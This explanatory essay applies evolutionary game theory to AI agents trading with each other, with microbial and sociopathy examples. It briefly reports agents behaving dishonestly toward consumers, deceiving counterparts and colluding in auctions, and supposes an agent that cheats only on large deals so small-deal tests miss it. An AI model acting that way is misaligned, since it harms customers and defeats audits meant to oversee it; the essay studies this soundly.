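# Can a minority of defectors persist among cooperative AI agents?

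## Payoffs that depend on how common a strategy is

AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks for people and firms, have begun to buy from and sell to one another. An agent in such a market can keep its agreements or break them, for example by taking a customer's money and not delivering the data. Suppose that nearly all the agents keep their agreements, and that someone introduces a few that do not. These few may vanish, spread until hardly any agent keeps an agreement, or settle at a small share of the market. They may settle there if cheating pays well while it is rare but badly once it is common. Such questions belong to evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that biologists developed in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour. The outcome depends on how the earnings of honest and dishonest agents change as dishonest agents become more common.

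Markets of this kind exist on a small scale. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a one-week classified-ads marketplace for employees in the AI company's San Francisco office, where agents acted for both buyer and seller. *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that the agents closed 186 transactions worth just over $4,000. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX was launching a marketplace where agents hire and pay each other, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). The analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million transactions on one blockchain network through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services, and over 87% of them were for ten cents or less. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) reports these figures but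 notes that they do not yet confirm a consolidated market.

It is uncertain whether most agents in such a market would keep their agreements. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 act as experts who sell to less informed consumers. The experts behaved dishonestly both by default and when instructed to maximise their own economic position. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) collects earlier findings that point the same way, including that agents deceive counterparts under pressure and tacitly collude in repeated auctions. A market would therefore have to become mostly honest before the question about rare cheats applies to it.

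### A game with two strategies

The simplest model treats each interaction as a game between two agents, each of which follows one of two strategies, cooperation or defection. A cooperator takes a loss or forgoes a gain to benefit its partner, while a defector takes the benefit of others' cooperation without returning it. The game has four payoffs, conventionally labeled R (the reward for mutual cooperation), S (the "sucker's" payoff, for cooperating with a defector), T (the temptation to defect, for defecting against a cooperator) and P (the punishment for mutual defection).

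| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defector earns | T = 5 | P = 1 |

With these numbers the game is a prisoner's dilemma, which is any game where T > R > P > S. An agent earns more by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. But two defectors earn 1 each, while two cooperators earn 3 each.

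Let y be the share, or frequency, of defectors in a large population where agents meet at random. A cooperator's average payoff is (1 − y)R + yS, and a defector's is (1 − y)T + yP. If 10% of agents are defectors, a cooperator averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, and a defector averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

The defector's lead at that point is 1.9. In general it is 2 − y, so it shrinks as defectors spread but never falls below 1. If agents copy whichever strategy earns more, defectors spread until they make up the whole population, and average earnings in the market fall as they do. At 90% defectors, a defector averages 1.4, less than half of what everybody earned when all cooperated. Defectors are still gaining ground then because the remaining cooperators average 0.3.

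This result assumes that partners meet at random and remember nothing. It can fail if meetings are not random. EvoLudo's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a guide to simulations of the game, explains that on a lattice, where agents deal only with their neighbours, cooperators may survive by forming clusters and coexist with defectors. The assumption of no memory is also doubtful for AI agents. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, which provides public registries of agents' identities and reputations. But an agent with a bad record may be able to return easily under a new name, so a registry does not guarantee that partners will know an agent's past. The game with random meetings and no memory is still the right starting point because it shows what any safeguard has to overcome.

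### From earning more to becoming more common

A strategy that earns more becomes more common only if something copies it. Fitness is the rate of this copying, and the theory assumes that it rises with the strategy's average payoff. In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, Taylor and Jonker (1978) wrote each strategy's fitness as a function of the population's state, which is the list of every strategy's share of the population. They named two copying mechanisms. Individuals may switch to strategies that are doing well, or fitter individuals may have more offspring, who behave as their parents did. Among AI agents, copying may mean that firms deploy more instances of an agent that earns well, that developers retrain models on profitable behaviour, or that agents imitate more successful rivals. How closely any of these follows payoff is an open question.

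The rule that Taylor and Jonker derived now goes by the name of the replicator equation. A strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. The reasoning is short. Let the number of defectors grow at a rate equal to their own fitness, while the population as a whole grows at the average fitness. The share of defectors is the first number divided by the second, so it grows at the difference between the two rates. Write d for the defectors' average payoff, c for the cooperators' and m for the average over everybody:

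dy/dt = y(d − m) = y(1 − y)(d − c)

The left-hand side is the speed at which the defectors' share changes. At 10% defectors in the prisoner's dilemma above, m is 2.89 and d − m is 1.71, so the share is rising. The factor y(1 − y) makes change slow when either strategy is rare and stops it when either is absent. If there are no defectors, y stays at zero however well a defector would have done, because the equation cannot introduce new strategies.

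Taylor and Jonker also gave a version for separate generations, which is easier to calculate by hand. Suppose every agent stays in the population after each round and adds, on average, as many copies of itself as its payoff. Defectors who start at 10% of the population then make up 14% after one round, 20% after two and 28% after three, and they first exceed half after six.

Under the replicator equation, a strategy spreads or declines according to its relative payoff, so dishonesty brings no advantage in itself, and cheats who lose money by cheating become rarer. The expert agents in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* were dishonest, but they also set their prices badly and lost money on average. The paper concludes that their strategy was not stable without some institution to redistribute income.

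### Strategies that resist invasion

A strategy invades a population if it increases in number from a very small initial share. The central concept for deciding when this can happen comes from *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973), which tried to explain why animals show restraint in fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle each other without using their fangs, and mule deer stags do not attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. Maynard Smith and Price asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal, because they found the accepted explanation, that unrestrained fighting would harm the species, too weak.

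Their answer used the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, which is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once everyone uses it. In the formal definition, E(I, J) is the payoff to an individual using strategy I against one using J. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, residents do better against each other than the newcomer does against them, so E(I, I) > E(J, I). If those two payoffs are equal, I must do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself, so E(I, J) > E(J, J). Defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets the first condition, since a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 while the defectors earn 1 against each other. Cooperation is not an ESS, because a lone defector among cooperators earns 5, more than the 3 that cooperators earn with each other.

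Maynard Smith and Price tested whether restraint could be stable by programming five fighting strategies and simulating 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. A win added 60 points and a serious injury subtracted 100, with small adjustments for scratches and for time saved. Three of the strategies are enough to show both kinds of frequency dependence. Hawk always uses dangerous tactics, while Mouse never uses them and runs from an opponent who does. Retaliator uses conventional tactics until its opponent uses dangerous ones, then hits back. Each row of the table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left.

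| | Against Mouse | Against Hawk | Against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 |

Take a population of Hawks and Mice only. A rare Hawk among Mice earns 80.0 against their 29.0 and multiplies. A rare Mouse among Hawks earns 19.5 against their −19.5, and it multiplies too. This is negative frequency dependence: a strategy does relatively worse as it becomes more common. With these payoffs the two types earn the same when Hawks make up about 57% of the population, and selection pushes the mix back there from either side. (That makes for stable coexistence, though with the Hawks in the majority.)

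The pattern reverses when Retaliators replace the Mice. A rare Hawk now earns −18.1 while the Retaliators around it earn 29.0, so it disappears. But a rare Retaliator among Hawks also does worse than they do, earning −22.3 to their −19.5. This is positive frequency dependence, in which a strategy does relatively better as it becomes more common. Hawks die out if they make up less than about 94% of the population and take over if they make up more. Hawk is the same strategy in both populations, so whether it persists depends on how the others respond to it.

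Negative frequency dependence is also not enough to stop a strategy from taking over. In the prisoner's dilemma, the defector's lead of 2 − y fits the definition because it falls as defectors become more common, but it stays positive, so defectors still take over. For a minority of defectors to be stable, their lead has to fall to zero while they are still less than half of the population.

In a population of Retaliators nobody starts a dangerous fight, so a Mouse earns the same 29.0 as everyone else. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS because no other strategy does better against it. But given this tie, their formal definition also requires Retaliator to earn more against Mouse than Mouse earns against itself, and both earn 29.0. Mice can therefore become more common by chance. A fourth strategy, Prober-Retaliator, occasionally tries a dangerous attack and keeps it up if the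 opponent does not hit back. Probing is an advantage only against Mice. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the main type once Mice exceed 7% of the population. In a market, similarly, agents that trust everyone do as well as careful ones while nobody cheats, but if enough of them accumulate, an opportunist can exploit them.

An ESS is a strategy or mixture that newcomers cannot invade, whereas a resting point of the replicator equation is a mixture that does not change over time. Taylor and Jonker showed that the two tests agree when there are only two strategies, apart from borderline cases, so either works for a population of only cooperators and defectors. With three or more strategies, a mixture can be stable under the replicator equation without being an ESS, and a group whose members act together and share their gains can then invade it.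 Such groups may be less unusual among software agents than among animals because one owner can run many agents, a possibility Gatta and colleagues raise. Taylor and Jonker also pointed out that the mathematics allows two readings of a mixed population. "10% defectors" can mean that one agent in ten always cheats or that every agent cheats one time in ten, which makes a large difference to anyone trying to find and remove the defectors.

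### Four fates of a rare defector

A single count of the defectors in a market is little help in predicting how the market will change, because a 5% share is compatible with any of four outcomes.

- Takeover: defectors earn more than cooperators at every frequency and end up replacing them, as in the prisoner's dilemma with random meetings and no memory.
- A stable minority: defectors earn more than cooperators while they are rare and less once they are common, and selection itself holds them at a share below one half.
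- Elimination below a threshold: defectors earn less than cooperators while they are rare and more once they are common, so a small group of them dies out and a large enough one takes over.
- Rarity kept up by mutation: defectors earn less than cooperators and selection keeps removing them, but new ones keep appearing through mutation, which covers any change of strategy that does not result from copying a more successful one.

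## When a minority of defectors is stable

When agents meet in random pairs, cooperators and defectors coexist if each strategy can invade the other. A rare defector meets almost only cooperators and earns T, while cooperators earn R from one another, so defection spreads if T > R. A rare cooperator meets almost only defectors and earns S, while defectors earn P from one another, so cooperation spreads if S > P. If both conditions hold, selection cannot eliminate either strategy, because whichever becomes rare earns more than the other.

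### The share at which defectors settle

Let L stand for the defectors' lead, which is their average payoff minus the cooperators'. If defectors make up a share y of the population,

L = (1 − y)(T − R) − y(S − P)

As y goes from 0 to 1, L moves in a straight line from T − R to −(S − P). If T > R and S > P, the line starts above zero, ends below it and crosses it exactly once. Setting L to zero and solving for y gives the crossing point:

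y* = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P))

Under the replicator equation, dy/dt = y(1 − y)L, this point is stable because the defectors' share rises below y*, where the lead is positive, and falls above y*, where the lead is negative. The population therefore approaches y* from any starting mix that contains both strategies.

The result does not depend much on the exact copying rule. Hofbauer and Sigmund's mathematical survey *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) covers agents that work out the best reply to the current population instead of copying one another. If the game allows stable coexistence, such a population moves to the same mixture and stays there.

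The signs of T − R and S − P determine the outcome of every two-strategy game of this kind, unless either difference is zero. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (2015) classifies the games by these signs, and its formula for the cooperators' equilibrium share equals 1 − y*.

| | S > P | S < P |
|---|---|---|
| T > R | Stable mixture | Defectors take over |
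| T < R | Cooperators take over | Whichever strategy starts above a threshold takes over |

In the prisoner's dilemma, T > R but S < P, so defectors can invade cooperators but cooperators cannot invade defectors. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), T − R is 2 and S − P is −1, so the formula gives an impossible defector share of 2, or 200%. The defectors' lead, 2 − y, would reach zero only at that share.

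Defectors are a minority in a stable mixture only if the temptation to defect, T − R, is smaller than the penalty for mutual defection, S − P. The temptation is the extra that an agent earns by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating with it. The penalty is the amount that an agent loses by meeting defection with defection instead of cooperation. For defectors to settle at 5%, the penalty has to be 19 times the temptation. In the contests between Hawks and Mice that Maynard Smith and Price simulated, the temptation was 51 and the penalty was 39, so the Hawks ended up in the majority.

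### The snowdrift game

The standard example of a game with a stable mixture is the snowdrift game, also known as chicken or hawk-dove. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Clearing the road is worth b to each of them and takes effort c, with b greater than c. From here on, c means this effort. If both shovel, they split the work. If only one does, the other gets home without working, and if neither does, both stay stuck. The payoffs are therefore R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0.

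The temptation is c/2, the half of the work that a defector avoids. The penalty for mutual defection is b − c, because a driver facing a defector still gains by clearing the road alone. Putting these into the formula gives

y* = (c/2) / (c/2 + b − c) = c / (2b − c)

| | b = 10, c = 1 | b = 10, c = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation, T − R | 0.5 | 4 |
| Penalty for mutual defection, S − P | 9 | 2 |
| Defectors at equilibrium | 5.3% | 67% |
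| Average payoff if everyone cooperates | 9.5 | 6 |
| Average payoff at equilibrium | 9.47 | 3.33 |

*Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) points out that the snowdrift game ends in a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors whatever the benefit b and cost c of cooperation. The higher c is relative to b, the fewer agents cooperate. Defectors are a minority if c is less than two-thirds of b, but keeping them at 5% or below requires c to be less than about a tenth of b. So coexistence is common in games like this, but a small minority of defectors requires a small temptation to defect and a large penalty for mutual defection. These conditions also limit the harm. The average payoff is only 0.3% lower than under full cooperation when 5.3% of agents defect, but 44% lower when 67% do.

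People's behaviour is at least consistent with this. In *If cooperation is likely punish mildly* (2013), volunteers played the snowdrift game at six cost-to-benefit ratios, and the ratio statistically significantly affected how much they cooperated. Defectors also stuck to defection more as the ratio rose. But the volunteers were not a population under selection, so the experiment tests the incentives and not the long-run share of defectors.

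If only some of the defectors are removed from such a population, the rest earn more than the cooperators and their share grows back. Suppose the operator of a market with b = 10 and c = 1 cuts the defectors from 5.3% to 1%. Under Taylor and Jonker's round-by-round rule, in which each agent adds a number of copies of itself equal to its payoff, the defectors' share doubles in about 21 rounds and keeps rising toward 5.3%. Removing every defector works as long as no new one arrives.

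Chance can also eliminate a small minority of defectors. The replicator equation assumes a very large population, but in a market of 200 agents a 5% share is only ten agents, and a run of bad luck can remove them all. *Stochastic evolutionary games in dynamic populations* (2015) describes a snowdrift game that settles at about 964 cooperators and 18 defectors, where random fluctuations are more likely to eliminate the defectors than the cooperators. The number of agents varies in this model, and births and deaths do not follow average payoffs as they do in the replicator equation. With the same payoffs, the formula for y* would put defectors at 53% instead of 2%. A prediction of a small minority therefore depends on how payoffs affect copying as well as on the payoffs.

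Ordinary trade between AI agents is probably not a snowdrift game. A simple model of trade is the donation game, where each agent can give up c to give its partner b. Here R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. The temptation, T − R, is c and S − P is −c, so defectors earn c more than cooperators however common they are, and they take over. The two games differ in whether an agent gets anything from its own work when its partner defects. Two agents that both need the same data set cleaned are in a snowdrift game, since either would rather do the job alone than go without. In trade, a customer who pays for data that never arrives would have done better not to pay. A stable minority of cheats can exist in that kind of market only if something else changes the payoffs, such as customers who stop checking sellers once cheating becomes rare.

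### Groups that need a volunteer

Suppose several agents rely on the same data feed and it breaks. One report to the provider would get it fixed for everybody, but each agent would prefer that another send it. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed this kind of situation as a game in which a single volunteer can benefit the whole group, but everyone loses if nobody volunteers.

A group has N agents. A volunteer earns b − c whatever the others do, and a defector earns b unless all of the other N − 1 agents defect too, in which case it earns nothing. If the agents come at random from a population with a share y of defectors, the chance of this is y multiplied by itself N − 1 times. The two strategies earn the same when b − c = b(1 − y^(N−1)), which gives

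y* = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

*Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann 1993) gives the same formula in different notation. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti 2009) derives it again for animals that must decide whether to raise the alarm about a predator. For two players, the formula reduces to c/b, which matches the general formula for pairs.

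Defectors become much more common as groups grow. In the table, the cost is one-tenth of the benefit. The middle column is for the snowdrift game extended to groups, where cooperators split the cost equally. *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions* (2008) derived the equation for that version and confirmed it with simulations.

| Group size | Defectors if volunteers split the cost | Defectors if each volunteer pays in full |
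|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 43% | 56% |
| 10 | 68% | 77% |

In groups of five where each volunteer bears the full cost, defectors stay in the minority only if that cost is below one-sixteenth of the benefit. To keep defectors at 5%, the cost would have to be 1/160,000 of the benefit.

Extra members do not make success more likely either. Archetti calculated that if the cost is 30% of the loss from failure, nobody volunteers in 9% of groups of two, 26% of groups of ten and 29% of groups of fifty. Relatedness between members reduces defection, because a volunteer's relatives benefit from its work. With a cost of one-tenth and groups of five, Archetti's formula puts defectors at 43% instead of 56% if the members are as closely related as full siblings. (Whether copies of one AI model count as relatives depends on what plays the part of reproduction among them.)

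A high share of defectors is less harmful here than it sounds. Defecting only means leaving a report to another agent when one report is enough. At equilibrium, each agent earns b − c on average, the same as if they all volunteered. If the group arranged for one member to do the job, the average would be higher, at b − c/N.

The picture changes if the group needs several volunteers. One agent's decision then matters only if the others are exactly one short. Archetti found that if a mixed equilibrium exists in this case there are two, a stable one with fewer defectors and an unstable one with more. His payoffs, for unrelated agents in groups of five and a cost of one-tenth of the benefit, give these values:

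| Volunteers needed out of five | Stable share of defectors | Share above which defectors take over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | none |
| 2 | 33% | 97% |
| 3 | 15% | 85% |
| 4 | 3% | 67% |
| 5 | none; defectors die out if rare | 44% |

The number of volunteers that a task requires can therefore matter more than the size of the group. A task that needs four agents out of five holds defectors to about 3%. At that share, a defector has roughly a one-in-ten chance that exactly one of the other four has also defected, in which case its own defection makes the task fail. If volunteering has a cost of one-tenth of the benefit, this risk offsets what the defector saves. But if the share of defectors rises above 67%, cooperation collapses. The rule of mutual invasion fails for these groups, because a minority of defectors can be stable even though cooperators could never have invaded a population of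 defectors, where a lone volunteer bears the cost and achieves nothing.

In experiments with small groups of people, defection rises with group size, as the formula predicts, but the exact rates differ. Diekmann's 1993 experiment with 328 students included two conditions in which all players faced the same cost, set at half the benefit. In pairs, 39% defected, against a prediction of 50%, and in groups of five, 72% did, against 84%. The formula did far worse when costs differed. In one condition, a player who could volunteer at a cost of 10 points faced a partner whose cost was 50. The formula predicts that the low-cost player defects 50% of the time and the partner 10%, but 5% of the low-cost players and 81% of their partners defected. The players apparently expected the one with the lower cost to volunteer.

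The evidence from larger groups is against the formula. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, ran one-shot games in groups of 3 to about 100 people. Volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew, and a higher cost of volunteering reduced it only in the smallest groups.

### Which agents do the defecting

The same rate of defection can come from a few agents that always defect, from all of them defecting occasionally, or from something in between. For example, at 5% defection, about what the snowdrift game gives for b = 10 and c = 1, a tenth of the agents might defect half the time. If meetings are random, the chance that a partner defects is 5% in all of these populations, so a given strategy earns the same in each.

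Hofbauer and Sigmund give the replicator equation for populations whose members may randomise their choices. Payoffs depend on the mix of types only through the population's average behaviour. In the snowdrift game, selection pushes that average toward y*, where every type earns the same payoff, whatever its own rate of defection. The equation can therefore predict how much defection there will be without predicting which members defect. This holds for the volunteer's dilemma as well as for games between pairs, as long as groups form at random each time.

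Two similar terms add to the confusion. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is something that an individual does. In the snowdrift game, "defect with probability y*" is an ESS. Call it I, and let J be a rival that defects with some other probability q. Against a partner using I, cooperation and defection pay the same, so J earns exactly what I does. The definition then turns to how each does against J:

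E(I, J) − E(J, J) = ((T − R) + (S − P))(y* − q)²

The right-hand side is positive for every q other than y*, so I passes the ESS test. "Always defect" and "always cooperate" both fail it because each can invade the other. A population of these two fixed types therefore contains no ESS, but at 5% defectors it is in what Maynard Smith calls an evolutionarily stable state, meaning that selection restores its composition after any disturbance that is not too large. Orzack, Hines and Gomulkiewicz (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, warn that people read ESS models as predictions about individuals, although some of them predict only the behavior of the population as a whole.

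In *Pure versus mixed strategists*, Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998) examined a series of models, including a hawk-dove game in a finite population, and found that selection does distinguish fixed types from randomisers, in subtle ways. The equation above shows that the effect can be small. If a shock raises defection to 10% in the snowdrift game with b = 10 and c = 1, an agent that defects with probability y* earns about 0.02 more than the population average of 9.4. This advantage disappears as the population returns to equilibrium.

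An auditor can easily tell these populations apart by keeping records of individual agents. Suppose 1,000 agents have each made 20 deals, and 5% of all deals were broken. If the defectors are a fixed type, 50 agents have broken every deal and 950 have broken none. If every agent instead breaks each deal with a 5% chance, about 358 agents have broken none, 377 have broken one and 265 have broken two or more.

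Fixed defectors and randomisers also need different remedies. Excluding an agent after its first broken deal removes fixed defectors at once and harms nobody else. In a population of randomisers, the same rule would exclude more than half of the agents within 14 deals each, and the rest would still defect 5% of the time. Replacing or retraining the model they all run might work, and so might changing the payoffs to lower y*.

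Making only some of the agents honest can fail to reduce overall defection. Suppose a developer fixes 20% of the agents to always cooperate, while the other 80% keep adapting their strategies to increase their payoffs. The fixed agents lower the average rate of defection below y*, which makes defection more rewarding for the rest. In the example with b = 10 and c = 1, the others increase their defection from 5.3% to 6.6%, and the population's average returns to 5.3%. On these assumptions, the average stays lower only if the honest agents make up more than 94.7% of the population.

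An agent may also defect under particular conditions instead of at random. In *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, Maynard Smith (1982) distinguished a true mixed strategy, where the different actions have equal payoffs, from a rule of the form "in situation 1, do A; in situation 2, do B", under which some individuals can do worse than others even when they choose their best available action. Biologists seem to find such rules more often than randomising. Gross (1996) reviewed differences in mating behaviour within a sex and concluded that nobody had found a true mixed strategy in nature. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) reports that randomising is common among people in small groups, but that larger groups contain some people who always volunteer and others who never do.

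Suppose an AI agent cheats only on deals above a certain value, and these make up 5% of its deals. Its overall defection rate would be the same as that of an agent that cheats on a random 5% of deals. An auditor who sorted the records by value could find the pattern, because all the defections would be on large deals. A test that used only small deals would detect no cheating.

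## Cheating minorities in microbes and the disputed case of sociopathy

Microbes multiply quickly, and biologists can mix cooperators and defectors in any ratio and count both afterwards. This has let them measure how a defector's success changes with its frequency. Nobody can run such an experiment on people, but the psychologist Linda Mealey argued in 1995 that sociopaths are defectors that selection keeps rare.

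### Yeast that share digested sugar

Baker's yeast can live on sucrose (table sugar), but it first has to split the sucrose into glucose and fructose with an enzyme, invertase. In *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) grew ordinary yeast together with defectors that do not make the enzyme. The defectors avoid the burden of making it and use sugar that other cells have split. Plenty is available because a cell captures only about 1% of the simple sugars it produces and the rest drifts away, according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a summary of the experiment.

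Defectors could invade a population of cooperators, and under a wide range of conditions cooperators could also invade a population of defectors, as in the snowdrift game. In most cases the two strains converged to an equilibrium where both survived.

The 1% that a cooperator keeps explains why cooperators recover when they are rare. If each cell in an all-cooperator culture has 1 unit of sugar available, then in a culture where defectors make up a share y, each defector has 0.99(1 − y) units and each cooperator has 0.01 more. A starving cell gains much more from a little extra sugar than a well-fed cell does, so the extra 0.01 helps cooperators most when they are rare. If growth were proportional to sugar, the extra 0.01 would add the same amount of growth at every y, and one strain would always replace the other.

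Suppose, for illustration, that growth equals the square root of the sugar supply and that making the enzyme lowers growth by 0.01. Among cooperators, the extra sugar adds only 0.005 to growth, so a rare defector does better. Among defectors it adds 0.1, ten times the cost, so a rare cooperator does better. The two strains grow equally fast when 75% of the cells are defectors. Changing the cost, or adding glucose that every cell can use, moves this point:

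| Cost of making the enzyme | Glucose added | Defectors at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | none | 0% |
| 0.006 | none | 30% |
| 0.01 | none | 75% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 units | 85% |
| 0.01 | 0.3 units | 100% |

Gore and colleagues also explained the coexistence with a model in which the benefits are nonlinear. They changed the outcome of the competition by varying the cost of cooperation or the glucose in the medium. In the example, defectors are a minority when the cost is 0.006, disappear when it is slightly lower, and become the majority when it is higher.

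Defectors do not always reduce a population's growth, either. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues concluded from experiments and a mathematical model that yeast can do best as a mixture of cooperators and defectors (*A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, 2010).

### Bacteria that share an iron scavenger

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases molecules that collect iron, and nearby cells can use the iron whether or not they helped make the molecules. Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007), in *Frequency Dependence and Cooperation*, tested three pairs of strains, each with a producer and a defector. They mixed the strains at ratios from one defector per 1,000 producers to 100 defectors per producer, then grew the mixtures for 24 hours in shaken vials where iron was scarce.

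In all three pairs, the defectors' advantage shrank as their starting share rose. Total growth fell too. Cultures that started with 100 defectors per cooperator ended up with roughly a tenth as many cells as those where defectors were scarce. Ross-Gillespie and colleagues proposed that the lower growth explains the smaller advantage. Defectors that divide slightly faster than cooperators increase their share slightly with every round of division, and a culture full of defectors stops growing after fewer rounds.

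In their simplest model, cooperators grow at rate 1 and defectors at rate 1 + b for a time T. The ratio of defectors to cooperators is then multiplied by

v = e^(bT)

If b is 0.1, the ratio of defectors to cooperators doubles in a cooperative culture that grows for 7 time units, and rises by 22% in a culture with many defectors that grows for only 2. This is negative frequency dependence, but v never falls below 1, so reduced growth can slow the defectors' takeover but not stop it.

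The experiments fit this limitation. In two of the three pairs, defectors were at least as fit as cooperators even when common, and Ross-Gillespie and colleagues expected such defectors to take over eventually unless groups of bacteria compete with one another. They noted that strains unable to make the iron scavenger often turn up in the lungs of patients with late-stage cystic fibrosis, typically without any producers. A stable mixture requires common defectors to do worse than cooperators, and they did significantly worse only in the third pair.

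The effect also depends on how long the bacteria grow and how much the strains differ. When Ross-Gillespie and colleagues stopped some cultures after 6 hours instead of 24, the frequency dependence was much weaker, and one of their analyses no longer detected it. Their theory predicts no frequency dependence if defection changes fitness only slightly, because cooperators benefit from cooperative neighbours just as defectors do, and the two benefits then cancel out.

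Clustering can stop defectors where reduced growth cannot. Let r measure how far a cell's supply of the shared molecule depends on its own production and that of its relatives, from 0 in a fully mixed population to 1 when each type lives apart. Ross-Gillespie and colleagues illustrated their model with a case where production halves a cell's growth and the benefit is proportional to the supply. Setting the two fitnesses equal gives a defector share of

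y = (1 − 2r) / (1 − r)

Defectors settle at 75% when r = 0.2 and at 33% when r = 0.4. They take over without clustering and die out when r is 0.5 or higher. In this example, then, defectors can remain a stable minority only if r is between one-third and one-half. Most of the clustering had been deliberately removed by shaking the vials, to isolate the effect of growth.

Other conditions can remove the advantage of defecting altogether. Sexton and Schuster (2017), in *Nutrient limitation determines the fitness of cheaters in bacterial siderophore cooperation*, found that making one of these iron-scavenging molecules reduces a cell's fitness only when the carbon or nitrogen it contains limits growth. Defectors spread to high frequency when carbon was scarce but not when phosphorus was, so whether a strain benefits from defecting can depend on its environment.

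Ross-Gillespie and colleagues counted at least 12 studies, covering seven microbial species, that found negative frequency dependence among defectors. The pattern looks common, but most of the studies did not test its cause.

### Mealey's argument about sociopathy

*The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (Mealey, 1995) describes sociopaths as people who lack social emotions such as guilt, shame, empathy and love but are not intellectually impaired. Mealey put their share at 3–4% of men and less than 1% of women. Her premise is that social emotions make people reliable partners. Guilt discourages a person from cheating even when they would gain from it, and visible emotions help others judge whom to trust. A reliable partner loses something in the short run but earns a good reputation. A person without these emotions can fake the signs of them and exploit people who trust those signs.

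Mealey next argued that the tendency is partly inherited. She cited twin studies that estimated the heritability of repeated property crime at about 0.60, meaning that genetic differences accounted for about 60% of the variation within the population studied. She also cited adoption studies suggesting that sociopathy itself has a substantial inherited component.

The third premise is that exploitation benefits the exploiter when it is rare. When cheats are few, they have many trusting partners, but as they spread, people become better at detecting deception. Mealey concluded that selection should hold cheating at a low frequency. Heritability and prevalence figures cannot establish this premise, because they do not show whether sociopaths have fewer surviving children when sociopathy is more common.

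She distinguished two groups. "Primary" sociopaths, who in game-theoretic terms always defect, have a strong genetic predisposition and should make up a small, constant share of every society. "Secondary" sociopaths have a weaker predisposition and defect only when poverty, bad parenting or rejection by other children puts them at a disadvantage, so their number should vary between societies.

### Objections to the evolutionary explanation

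Mealey used the prisoner's dilemma to describe social life. Andrew Colman objected in *Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and mixed-strategy evolutionary equilibria* (1995) that this two-person game was the wrong model. When partners are matched at random, defectors take over. Mealey appealed to reputation, which can change the payoffs, but she did not derive an equilibrium from it. Colman proposed a many-person version of chicken (the snowdrift game), which has a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. Colman and Wilson developed this into a full model with replicator dynamics in *Antisocial personality disorder*.

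With this repair, Colman's equilibrium determines the proportion of antisocial *choices*, not the proportion of sociopaths. It also does not explain by itself why the share is low. In a two-person game of chicken, the formula for y* gives 3% only if the penalty for mutual defection is about 32 times the temptation to defect.

Carmichael (1995), in *Cheaters never prosper, sometimes*, questioned whether a stable minority of cheats should be expected. In a 1988 model by the economist Robert Frank, selection soon reverses a small increase in cheats, but Carmichael was not convinced that this applied to sociopathy. He pointed out that many attractive evolutionary models have no small, stable share of cheats. Choosing between the models would require firm evidence about early human societies, and he thought an evolutionary origin of sociopathy was unproven without it.

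*The sociopathy of sociobiology* (Crusio, 1995) criticizes the genetic premise. Even a heritability of 0.60 leaves a large role for the environment, and twin and adoption studies do not fully separate genes from conditions before birth and in early childhood. Crusio also thought it contradictory to explain one continuous trait by two evolutionarily stable strategies. A fixed type and a conditional one can coexist in principle, but if both exploit the same victims, an increase in secondary sociopaths should make it harder for primary ones to succeed, and the share of primary sociopaths would then vary between societies. Mealey's point that gene frequencies change too slowly to follow social conditions could explain a constant share over a few generations, but is unlikely to explain one across societies that have differed for much longer.

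Crusio returned to the subject in *The sociobiology of sociopathy: An alternative hypothesis* (2004), arguing that at least one other hypothesis fits Mealey's data equally well. If so, the data do not favour frequency-dependent selection.

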